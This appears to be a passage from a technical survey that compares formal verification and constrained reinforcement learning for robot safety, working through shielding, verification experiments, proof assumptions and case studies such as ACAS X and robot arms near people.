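samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 1,000 states, 5 actions, μ = 0.001 and 99% confidence, this is about 20,700 samples per pair, or 104 million in total. If an event could be as rare as one in a million, the total would be 104 billion. In return, the learner can choose a policy that, with 99% confidence, stays within its damage limit in every run that has any probability.

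### Two differences and four combinations

The argument for a difference in kind thus conflates what an engineer requires of the robot with how the engineer shows that the robot meets the requirement. The requirement may apply to every run or to an average over runs, and the evidence may be a proof from a model or a sample of runs. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

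| | Requirement on every run | Requirement on an average |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof from a model** | The braking theorem: no run of the model has a collision | Probabilistic model checking: the model's expected number of collisions is at most 0.01 |
| **Sample of runs** | 10,000 test runs without a collision: the collision rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 | SafeVLA: the average cost in the test houses was below the budget |

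People tend to treat the two differences as one because verification usually belongs in the top left and constrained learning in the bottom right.

Proofs about averages are less familiar. Manganaris and colleagues mention probabilistic model checking among the formal methods developed for robots without learned components. It extends ordinary model checking to models that give the probability of each step. The program calculates how likely the robot is to reach an unsafe state, rather than whether it can reach one, or the cost the robot will incur on average.

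Suppose that in each period a robot with a clear path reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise meets a person. When it meets someone, it collides with probability 0.05 and otherwise has a clear path again. Let x be the expected number of collisions from a clear path, and y the expected number once the robot has met someone. A collision ends the run, so

x = 0.1y and y = 0.05 + 0.95x

The solution is x ≈ 0.0055, or about one collision in 181 runs. This proves that the model meets a budget of 0.01, but also that collisions will occur. The calculation covers runs of every length and needs no sampling. It can also allow for uncertainty about the probabilities. The model stays within the budget as long as the chance of a collision at each meeting is at most about 9%.

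A tester could instead simulate 10,000 runs of the same model and would expect about 55 collisions. That would be strong evidence that the average is below 0.01, but another 10,000 runs would give a slightly different number. If the policy leaves some choices open, a probabilistic model checker can also calculate the highest expected cost over all the ways of making them, whereas a simulation covers only the choices made in its runs.

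FEARL's certificates could easily be mistaken for proofs because its rules apply to every input in a certified region, but the certificates are based on samples. Verification-guided shielding has the same kind of requirement and supports it with a proof.

Taken separately, the requirements differ in kind, and so does the evidence. A requirement on every run still holds after refinement, and a single violation refutes it. Neither is true of a positive budget for average violations. Any finite number of clean runs also leaves some sampling error, which a proof avoids. But neither difference determines which robot is safer. If the tests resemble real use, a million runs without a collision support a much lower collision rate than a valid proof that the average is at most one in 100.

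## Experiments that compare or combine the two

Researchers have tried both approaches on the same robots, because a verifier can check a policy produced by constrained learning, and a constrained learner can train on costs taken from a specification. Many of these experiments use *mapless navigation*, in which a robot drives to a target using its distance sensors instead of a map.

### Verifying policies after training

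*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated Turtlebots, small wheeled robots, to reach targets in a room 4 m across. The policy network received 11 laser distance readings and the target's distance and direction. Three rules defined safe behaviour: the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close in front, turn left when one is close on the left, or turn right when one is close on the right.

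The simulator records an ordinary cost only when the robot collides, so a learner has to collide many times to learn which situations are dangerous. Marchesini and colleagues proposed a *violation score*, which measures how often the network picks the forbidden action on inputs that a rule covers. A verifier took more than two and a half minutes to calculate the score exactly, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Checking 100 random inputs took a twentieth of a second and gave an estimate of 76.0% on a set of partly trained networks, close to the exact 76.5%. Marchesini and colleagues therefore used sampling during training and ran the verifier afterwards.

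The experiment compared four versions of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One learned from reward alone, one subtracted a fixed penalty for collisions, one used a multiplier, and one subtracted the violation score. The multiplier's budget was set to the average cost under the fixed penalty. The table shows how the policies performed in a larger, unfamiliar room, where the robot could pass through obstacles at a cost. The last column gives the average cost divided by the average number of goals.

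| Training | Goals reached | Cost | Violation score (%) | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 | 5.2 |
| Fixed penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 | 4.0 |
| Multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 7.3 |
| Violation score | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 2.3 |

The policy trained with the multiplier had an average cost almost as low as the one trained with the violation score, but mostly because it reached only a third as many goals. Its cost per goal was the highest of the four, higher even than that of the policy trained without regard for safety.

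The paper concludes that training on costs leaves more violations than training on the violation score. This is clearly true of the fixed penalty, but the multiplier's score was less than one percentage point worse. The comparison also favours the policy trained on the violation score, because it was tested on the same score. That policy's low collision cost is better evidence that the method works.

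Average cost also doesn't measure how the robot would act in situations it did not meet. Even the best policy would choose a forbidden action for almost a fifth of the inputs that the rules cover. The score counts all these inputs equally, although many may never occur. For example, the rule about driving forward lets the other ten laser distances take any value. The score therefore doesn't mean that the robot crashes in a fifth of its encounters with obstacles.

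*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) applies a verifier to 780 navigation policies, each of which had succeeded in at least 96% of its test runs. The verifier checks whether a policy would ever collide in a single step and whether it could get stuck in a loop. Getting stuck in a loop is a liveness failure. Proving one normally takes an infinite run, but a short check is enough here. Suppose a policy turns the robot left and then right by the same angle. If nothing else has moved, the robot is back where it started with the same sensor readings, so a deterministic policy will repeat the two turns forever. A policy that succeeds in 96% of its test runs could still have such loops, either among its failed runs or in situations the tests never reached.

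*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* reuses Turtlebot policies from earlier verification work. It calls the single-step property verified there "very basic", because the property covers only whether the robot would drive into a wall directly in front of it. The paper extends the property to walls k steps away.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) used constrained learning first and verification second. Their original policies reached the target in about 95% of runs, but some turned back and forth on the spot, turned the long way round, or failed to drive towards an unobstructed target straight ahead. For each of these habits, they wrote a short program specifying which action to block. During training, the program added 1 to that habit's cost whenever the policy chose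 a blocked action, but still let the robot take it. Each habit's cost had its own multiplier.

Much as in Marchesini and colleagues' experiment, ordinary multiplier training tended to reduce the cost at the expense of the task, so the researchers had to modify the algorithm. They then verified several safety properties of the trained networks and concluded that the method produces agents that are safe in "any" environment. A proof about a network's outputs can cover every possible sensor reading, but this robot's network received only seven laser distances, which would miss an obstacle that fits between two rays.

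### REVEL and constrained policy optimisation

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues) compared constrained policy optimisation (CPO) with REVEL, a system that keeps the robot safe throughout training. REVEL's policy has two parts, a neural network and a simple shield made of linear rules. A verifier finds an invariant that the shield preserves. At each step, REVEL computes every state that the network's action could lead to in the worst case. If all of them satisfy the invariant, the robot carries out the action; otherwise it follows the shield.

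Most shields stay the same throughout training, but REVEL improves its shield as the network learns. It repeats three stages:

- It makes a neural copy of the current shield.
- It trains this network by reinforcement learning, with the shield still protecting the robot.
- It searches for a new shield that imitates the trained policy as closely as possible, and accepts only one that the verifier can prove safe.

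The verifier never has to analyse the neural network. This is essential because the leading neural network verifiers of the time failed to verify any network from these tasks within half an hour.

The experiment covered ten simulated tasks, including driving along a road, avoiding an obstacle and following another car. CPO violated the safety requirement during training in eight of them. The average number of violations per training run ranged from 1 in an obstacle task to 9,906 in balancing a pendulum. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for violations also violated the requirement in eight tasks, and CPO had more violations than this simpler method in five of the ten. REVEL's proofs rule out violations as long as its model is correct.

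But REVEL had information that CPO lacked. Anderson and colleagues wrote a worst-case model of each task by hand and supplied a safe initial shield. CPO had to discover which states were unsafe by entering them, so it could hardly have avoided every violation in training. The results show how valuable a correct model is, but not that REVEL would have done better than CPO without one.

The violations also occurred during training, whereas a buyer of the robot would care more about how the finished policy behaves. The paper gives only two examples of this. CPO's trained policy went safely around the unsafe area in the obstacle task but crashed into the car ahead in the car-following task.

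Comparing REVEL with the same system using a fixed shield is fairer, because both had the same model. REVEL performed better in four of the ten tasks, two of them by a wide margin. Its paths around the obstacle were also smoother, while the fixed shield produced a visible bend where it took over.

The improvement required a lot of computing time. Finding new shields took 87% of training time on average in eight of the tasks. For one of the road tasks, finding the shields took about seven hours and training the network took 16 minutes.

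### Comparing three kinds of shield

Krasowski and colleagues benchmarked three kinds of shield (masking, replacement and projection) on two tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor steady in gusts of limited strength. They trained policies with five reinforcement learning algorithms, ten times each, and gave all three shields the same set of safe states.

None of the shielded policies left the safe set, even during training. The unshielded policies still committed violations after their performance levelled off. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. As with the wheeled robot, projection tends to leave the robot at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step.

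As with REVEL, the shields had a model that the unshielded learners did not. Krasowski and colleagues calculated the safe states from the equations of motion and the limits on the gusts. The unshielded learners also used ordinary reinforcement learning, not constrained learning, so the benchmark does not show how a constrained learner would have compared. The tasks have only two and six state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues report that one step of their method requires too much computation for systems with many more.

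### ShieldVLA

No one has a model like the ones in these experiments for a household robot that works from camera images. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead trains a network to approximate the value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is positive where the robot can still avoid danger and negative where it can't.

Where this network, the *safety critic*, estimates that the robot can stay safe, the policy trains only for reward. In other situations, the policy trains only to increase the critic's value. A multiplier adjusts the strength of this recovery training to keep the average cost near a budget, so ShieldVLA is still a form of constrained learning.

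The critic needs a measure of how safe each moment is, which a camera does not provide. A separate vision-language model therefore rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. Tayal and Nambi combine the ratings into a safety margin, using one label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

ShieldVLA was compared with SafeVLA's training method in five environments. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task without any violations.

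| Environment | Average cost, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA | Reduction | Success, SafeVLA → ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car seen from above | 2.66 → 1.30 | 51% | 22% → 32% |
| Indoor wheeled robot | 14.6 → 6.90 | 53% | 34% → 54% |
| Household navigation | 1.82 → 1.44 | 21% | 59% → 68% |
| Household fetching | 8.98 → 5.50 | 39% | 34% → 49% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 13.4 → 3.50 | 74% | 34% → 45% |

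The paper reports that ShieldVLA reduced cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The success rate figure matches the table, but the 57% does not, because the five cost reductions in the table average 47% and the total cost fell by 55%.

SafeVLA's developers reported that it succeeded in 86.5% of object searches, with an average cost of 1.854. Here, its average cost in household navigation was almost the same, but only 59% of runs met the stricter definition of success, which also requires a run to be free of violations. If the two tests are comparable, about a third of SafeVLA's successful runs included at least one violation.

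Tayal and Nambi credit the improvement to how the critic switches between the two kinds of training. To test this on the indoor wheeled robot, they used the same critic to set an ordinary penalty instead, which gave a cost of 7.80 and a success rate of 33%. Most of the reduction in cost relative to SafeVLA therefore came from the critic and its image ratings, while the switching accounts for the higher success rate.

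ShieldVLA also handled new colours and lighting better than SafeVLA. In household navigation, changing both together raised SafeVLA's cost from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. ShieldVLA's critic only affects training, and despite its name, the system has no shield when the robot is running. This rules out Tayal and Nambi's suggestion that the critic becomes more cautious when images look unfamiliar, and so steers the robot to safety earlier.

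### Why a learned reachability function is not a proof

The most obvious difference between ShieldVLA's critic and an exact reachability function is that the critic is a network trained on a sample of situations and may be wrong about others. The image ratings it learns from may also be wrong. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge both possibilities and therefore present safety as an experimental result.

Another difference is in the equation itself. The critic learns a function Q that satisfies

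Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min( ℓ(s), E[ max Q(s′, a′) ] )

where ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor. The average E replaces the worst case that a verifier would use. Suppose the current margin is 0.3, and the next state is equally likely to have a value of 0.3 or −0.1. The average is 0.1, so with γ = 0.99 the critic's value is about 0.10. The critic rates the action as safe, although half of the runs will end in a violation.

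Discounting causes errors even when nothing is left to chance. Suppose the margin is 1 for the next 20 steps and then falls to −0.1 for good, whatever the robot does. Working backwards through the equation gives a present value of

1 − 1.1γ²⁰

which is also about 0.10 when γ = 0.99. Even a perfectly trained critic would rate this state as safe. A discount factor closer to one makes such errors rarer.

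### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes constrained training inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would show if the robot carried out a given series of actions. The policy makes 16 attempts at a task inside this model. One network rates the progress in the predicted video, and another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step. Training then favours attempts with more progress and a lower probability of contact, using a multiplier to balance the two. The robot can therefore learn from predicted collisions without hitting anything, although the developers needed 750 simulated runs with collisions for each group of tasks to train the networks.

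The experiment used SafeLIBERO, the tabletop tasks on which AEGIS, a barrier-function filter, was first tested. All methods started from the same vision-language-action model. The last column gives the share of completed tasks that had no collision.

| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without collision | Share without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88% |
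| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

SafeDojo's rate of completing tasks without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of SafeVLA, the best of the other methods. But the two had collisions in the same share of the tasks they completed, so SafeDojo's advantage came from completing more tasks. When obstacles were placed where they had not been during training, the lead shrank to about one run in 800.

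AEGIS had the smallest share of collisions but completed far fewer tasks than the original model. In its developers' tests with a different vision-language-action model, the filter had increased the number of completed tasks. How a shield affects task performance evidently depends on the policy it is applied to.

SafeDojo's budget limits predicted contact, not actual collisions. The method scores each attempt by averaging its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. An attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other predicted risk scores 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. The selected policy had an average predicted score of 0.101, about half the budget, but 17% of its completed tasks included a collision. The paper states that meeting this budget does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use. Errors in the predicted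 video can also accumulate over a long task.

The results depended on the multiplier's starting value, even though the multiplier adapts. On one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 38% of runs when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so an engineer still had to choose a good starting value, much as with a fixed penalty.

On a physical robot, SafeDojo completed 76% of its attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision. These were the best averages among the methods tested, but the paper advises caution because the number of trials was modest.

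### Training with a verifier in the loop

A verifier can also find mistakes for the policy to learn from. Teuber and colleagues retrained their car-following network on the regions of inputs where it failed. The verifier then has to check the whole network again, because retraining can introduce new mistakes. Mitsch suggests two other ways to handle a region of failures: dividing it into smaller parts, some of which may turn out to be safe, or handing control to a fallback there.

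Mitsch also proposes deriving part of the reward from the proof. Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.35 m from the obstacle, moving at 1 m/s, and accelerates. A collision cost stays at zero until the robot crashes a few steps later. But the braking proof requires a distance of 0.4075 m, so a reward based on it could immediately penalize the 0.0575 m shortfall. The learner would then find out which action was the mistake without crashing. Mitsch outlines this framework but doesn't test it.

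Training can also enlarge the set of inputs that a verifier can certify. Training on Marchesini and colleagues' violation score does this, since each input that stops violating a rule is one more that a verifier can certify. When they ran the verifier on the finished networks, those trained on the score had the smallest share of violations overall. Only the verifier's result counts as a proof, because the score that guided training was computed from samples.

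In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues start from a controller that is already safe. They add random changes to its commands and widen the range of changes until a test run violates the specification. A learning algorithm then searches for the most useful changes within the widest range that passed. Their example is a mobile robot that must turn in a prescribed direction when it is about to meet a moving obstacle.

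The learned policy then has to pass the test again, because a learner may choose combinations of changes that random draws hardly ever produce. If each change is equally likely to speed the robot up or slow it down, ten random changes will all speed it up only about once in 1,000 tries. A learner rewarded for arriving early might choose ten such changes every time. The paper calls these tests verification, but they give the same statistical evidence as any series of runs without a violation. A series of 299 such runs is enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate the specification.

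Placing a shield over a policy during training changes what the policy learns. Suppose the wheeled robot's policy outputs a command to accelerate when the robot is 0.40 m from the obstacle, and the shield brakes instead. If the learner pairs that command with the reward that followed the braking, the policy may learn that commanding acceleration there is harmless. It then depends on the shield and may be dangerous without it. Anderson and colleagues identified a related problem in REVEL. When the shield acts, the outcome doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. Their bound on how far REVEL may fall short of the best policy therefore grows with the probability that the shield intervenes.

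In their benchmark of shields, Krasowski and colleagues found that the most effective of several remedies was to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened. With both replacement and projection, this gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the policies received more reward than the average unshielded policy. Recording the shield's action instead of the one the policy proposed helped with projection but made replacement worse, probably because a replacement action can be very different from any the policy would have chosen.

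An engineer who uses constrained learning under a shield should therefore limit the shield's interventions rather than collisions. If the shield works, the robot never collides, so a constraint on collisions is always satisfied. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the policy trains as if safety didn't matter. A limit on interventions would raise the multiplier whenever the policy relied on the shield too often, while the shield continued to prevent collisions.

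## What a proof guarantees about a robot in the real world

Every theorem about a robot has an "if" in it. If the wheeled robot starts with more than its stopping distance, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² and chooses an action at least every 0.1 s, then it never hits the obstacle in any run. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a theorem of the same form about ACAS X, a system that advises airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close:

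(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

Here L means that the current advice is safe for the aircraft's positions and speeds, *init* means that certain constants have sensible values, and *nocol* means that there is no collision. If L is false at the start, the formula is still true, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows. The equations of motion inside the brackets are also assumptions, since the theorem covers only aircraft whose motion follows them.

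Suppose a theorem needs assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and nothing else. A violation can then happen only when at least one of them fails, so

P(violation) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails)

If a proof rests on six assumptions and each fails in one hour out of 100,000, the robot violates its specification in at most six hours out of 100,000. The true figure is probably lower, because an assumption can fail without causing a violation. A wet floor, for example, does no harm unless the robot needs its full brakes. Engineers still have to estimate these failure rates by measuring brakes, people and computers, but the proof lets them test the brakes a thousand times in a workshop instead of waiting for collisions.

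An engineer can also make assumptions that contradict each other. A prover can then derive any conclusion from them, and the resulting theorem applies to no robot. Finding one run that meets every assumption rules out such a contradiction.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.36 m from the obstacle and moving at 1 m/s. The proved rule lets it hold its speed for another 0.1 s before braking fully, because it needs only 0.35 m to do both. The table shows what happens if the brakes match the model, and if a wet floor makes them half as strong.

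| Time (s) | Distance and speed, braking at 2 m/s² | Distance and speed, braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.36 m, 1.0 m/s |
| 0.1, starts braking | 0.26 m, 1.0 m/s | 0.26 m, 1.0 m/s |
| 0.3 | 0.10 m, 0.6 m/s | 0.08 m, 0.8 m/s |
| 0.4 | 0.05 m, 0.4 m/s | 0.005 m, 0.7 m/s |
| 0.41 | still braking | hits the obstacle at 0.69 m/s |
| 0.6 | stops 0.01 m away | |

The robot followed its rules and the proof contains no mistake. A much smaller error would also have caused a collision. With brakes of 1.9 m/s², only 5% weaker than in the model, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.11 m/s.

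The simplest remedy is to prove the theorem for the weakest brakes the robot might have. With braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.6 m of clear space to hold its speed, and it must keep that distance even on a dry floor, where it could stop sooner. Fulton and Platzer offer a less cautious alternative in their work on learning with several models. The robot starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It discards any model that an observation contradicts.

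With one model for dry floors and one for wet floors, the wheeled robot would at first keep the longer distance. The first time it braked for 0.1 s, its speed would fall by 0.2 or 0.1 m/s, and the size of the drop would show which model was right. In a simulated car-following task where an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration, this method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes. Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, justified speculative control, had 204.

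Their theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate throughout. If the wheeled robot learned on a dry floor that its brakes were strong, it would discard the wet-floor model, and the guarantee would no longer cover a puddle further on.

### Limits on what others can do

The passive safety rule requires the wheeled robot to have about 1.38 m of clear space before it accelerates near people walking at up to 1.5 m/s. For someone running at 3 m/s, it requires about 2.36 m. A robot that keeps only 1.38 m clear may still be moving when a running child reaches it.

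Every proof of collision avoidance has to assume some limit on how the other vehicle can move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) treats an encounter between two aircraft as a game in which a pilot has to avoid the other aircraft whatever it does. The pilot cannot always win against a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft, so the paper's theorems assume a limit on the other aircraft's vertical acceleration.

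A proof may no longer hold if these limits change. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe for aircraft whose motion stayed within certain bounds. Relaxing the bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters, although changing the networks' costs could restore the guarantee.

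Ordinary training also relies on assumptions about other people's behaviour, usually unstated. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a network that learned to follow a simulated car. The car in front obeyed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of equations for how drivers follow traffic, and rarely braked hard. Sampling found 538 crashes behind such a car and 3,593 behind one that made an emergency stop. If emergency stops were rare in training, a limit on average cost would give them little weight, whereas a verifier gives them the same weight as anything else its model permits.

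### Sensors that miss the wall

*Case Study* (2019) provides the clearest test of a verified controller outside its model, using a racing car about a tenth of full size. A neural network steered the car around a corner using 21 laser distance readings, and a verifier tried to prove that the car would not hit the walls. The researchers then ran the physical car in a corridor with the same dimensions as the one in the model.

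The corridor had reflective surfaces, which the model did not include. When a laser ray bounces off such a surface, the sensor may receive no return, and the reading looks like open space. One verified controller completed nine of its ten runs safely with most of these surfaces covered, but crashed in all ten with them uncovered. The number of safe runs for a second verified controller dropped from nine to two.

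| | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven controllers that the tool verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five controllers that it did not verify | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

The paper concludes from the runs covered by a proof that verification correlates strongly with safe performance. The totals do not support this, because controllers without a proof did equally well. This result doesn't make the proofs wrong. The verification tool crashed or ran out of time on the five controllers without a proof, which is not evidence that they were unsafe. The robot also crashed in some covered runs because of sensor faults that the model left out.

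An engineer can add the fault to the model. When the researchers removed five laser rays near the corner in simulation, the controller that had crashed in every uncovered run was safe in only 24% of simulated runs. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) goes further by treating the reflected rays as noise in the verified model. With a better model, an engineer can discover that a controller is unsafe but still has to find a safe one, and the original researchers could not train a network that handled the missing rays.

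### Decisions that arrive late

The proof for the wheeled robot assumes at most 0.1 s between decisions. If the robot begins to accelerate 0.41 m from the obstacle and makes its next decision 0.2 s later, it will be 0.19 m away and moving at 1.2 m/s. Even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 0.82 m/s.

*SOTER* (2018) documents this kind of failure in drones. It describes a programming framework that pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one and switches to the trusted one when danger is near. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the trusted controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the software had decided to switch, but the computer did not run the trusted controller soon enough. SOTER's developers believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these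 crashes.

Checks that run while the robot is moving add delay. According to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), a vehicle must compute a reachable set before its next control decision, typically within 10 to 100 milliseconds. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, warn that a safety check on a vision-language-action model may reach the correct decision too late to matter.

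### Rounding and mistakes in the verifier

A proof about a neural network usually concerns the network as a mathematical function, but a robot runs the network on a chip that rounds numbers. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the chip's precision and the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴.

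Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a saboteur could exploit this to hide dangerous behaviour in a network. The saboteur could build in a sum of this kind as a switch, which has one value in the exact arithmetic that the verifier's proof is based on and another on the robot's chip, where it turns the harmful behaviour on. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on such networks.

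These were deliberate attacks. In an honestly built network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter only when an output is very close to a limit. A small safety margin would handle most of those cases but wouldn't stop a saboteur. Szász and colleagues want verifiers to analyse the network as the chip will run it, which they argue is much harder computationally. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound.

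The verifier's own arithmetic can be wrong too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found small changes to images that altered a network's answer, even though a verifier had certified that no such change could. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed. One safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof in full, so that a much simpler program can check each step.

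The software on the robot must also match the software in the proof. In their experiments with several models, Fulton and Platzer translated the proved safety conditions into Python by hand. They note that a verified compiler can do this translation without the risk of copying mistakes.

### Hazards that are hard to specify

Even if all these assumptions hold, the robot is only as safe as its specification. Manganaris and colleagues write that the aim of making systems behave "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity". For a wheeled robot in a corridor, a short formula removes most of the ambiguity. It is harder to specify what it means for a household robot to put a glass down safely.

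An engineer might require the centre of the glass to be at least 10 cm from the edge of the table. But a glass 15 cm from the edge may be in danger if a toddler can reach it or someone is about to unfold a newspaper, while one 5 cm from the edge may be safe in an empty room. The hazard depends on what people are likely to do next, what is in the glass and who would step on the pieces. Adding a clause for each case would make the specification longer without ever completing it, and the verifier would need a model of the people and objects involved in each one.

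Constrained learning can work without a formal definition of what the robot must avoid. People can look at a recording and say that a glass is in a dangerous place, even if they can't define one, and a training program can penalize the robot for each placement they flag. Engineers could also train a network to imitate these judgements and use its output in a specification. A verifier might then prove that the robot never puts a glass anywhere the network classifies as dangerous, but the proof would not cover the network's mistakes.

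### Specifications from data and from language

Software can also infer a specification from examples. Suppose people put down 200 glasses and none is closer than 12 cm to the edge. A program that looks for the tightest rule consistent with the examples would forbid anything under 12 cm. But the examples don't show whether 11 cm is dangerous or whether people just prefer the middle of the table. Examples of glasses that fell would help, and so would asking people about new positions near the limit.

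Engineers can also have a language model translate an instruction into temporal logic. Take "stay away from the stairs until I come back". One translation is

¬stairs U back

By the definition of "until", this also requires the person to come back eventually. If they never do, the robot violates the formula even if it never goes near the stairs. A better translation allows for this:

(¬stairs U back) ∨ □¬stairs

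Both formulas are grammatical, so a syntax check would accept either. A solver can compare two translations by looking for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. Here it would find the run in which the person never returns, and the user could say whether the robot did anything wrong. This method would also have exposed the misplaced brackets in the conference-room example. It misses mistakes that both translations share, and shared mistakes are quite likely if both translations come from the same language model.

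*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements from traffic laws and uses them to monitor vehicles as they drive. When the monitor reports a violation, engineers can trace it to the legal requirement behind it. A lawyer can then check whether the manoeuvre was really illegal, which also helps catch errors in the specification.

### ACAS X

ACAS X shows how much of a real system a proof can cover. Its developers, led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated how aircraft are likely to move. They then had a computer calculate a table scoring each piece of advice in each situation, rather than writing the advice by hand. The scores balance the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

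In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to verify the table. Their specification forbids two aircraft from coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other at the same time. They derived a formula for the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe, and proved in KeYmaera that a pilot who follows advice satisfying the formula never violates the specification. A program then compared the formula with the table at 648,591,384,375 points.

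With a pilot who takes three seconds to react, the program found that the table gave unsafe advice at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, even though safer advice was available. The other 97.7% include unsafe points where no available advice could meet the safety condition.

In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass each other about 22 seconds later, more than 1,000 ft apart vertically. ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, so the pilot levels off, and the other aircraft comes within 67 ft vertically. The developers traced the problem mainly to how the table estimated horizontal timing, and began to correct it.

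The proof assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds perfectly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot complies in time. It doesn't cover encounters with several aircraft. The comparison with the table also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground, and it checked only the points in the table. Between those points, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, so the advice that scores best there may not score best at any of them.

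Some counterexamples may also be harmless, because the model assumes that the pilot follows the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X often corrects its advice a few seconds later.

Cleaveland and colleagues later removed the assumption of straight flight and proved that, from certain positions, a pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft, even if that aircraft changes course within set limits. This result is weaker in one respect, because it proves that a safe manoeuvre exists but the pilot still has to choose it.

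### Robot arms near people

When a robot arm shares a workspace with people, a shield can check its movements one at a time, because verifying the whole policy would take too long. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) add such a shield to a learned policy. Before each short movement, the shield computes everywhere the person could be by the time the arm has stopped. If the arm could still be moving when the person reaches it, the shield stops the arm with a manoeuvre it has already checked.

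The guarantee depends on how fast people can move. Thumm and Althoff refer to ISO 13855, an international standard that sets the position of safety equipment according to how fast parts of the body approach. If a hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.3 s to stop, the hand can cover 0.6 m in that time. The arm must therefore start braking while the hand is still at least 0.6 m from anywhere the arm could reach before it halts. If the cameras take another 0.1 s to notice the hand, the required distance grows to 0.8 m.

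A robot that kept such distances could not hand someone a tool. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) therefore allows contact as long as the arm's energy is low enough, drawing on research into how hard a robot can hit people without hurting them.

Both guarantees concern the arm's own movement and assume that the sensors have detected the person. They don't prevent the arm from dropping a heavy object on someone's foot, and a slow arm is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

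### Road vehicles

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff propose checking each planned trajectory while the car is driving, because verifying every traffic situation in advance is impractical. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a test of an early version on a real car at Carnegie Mellon University. Their verifier computes all the positions that the car and the other road users could occupy at each moment, and accepts a plan if the two sets never overlap.

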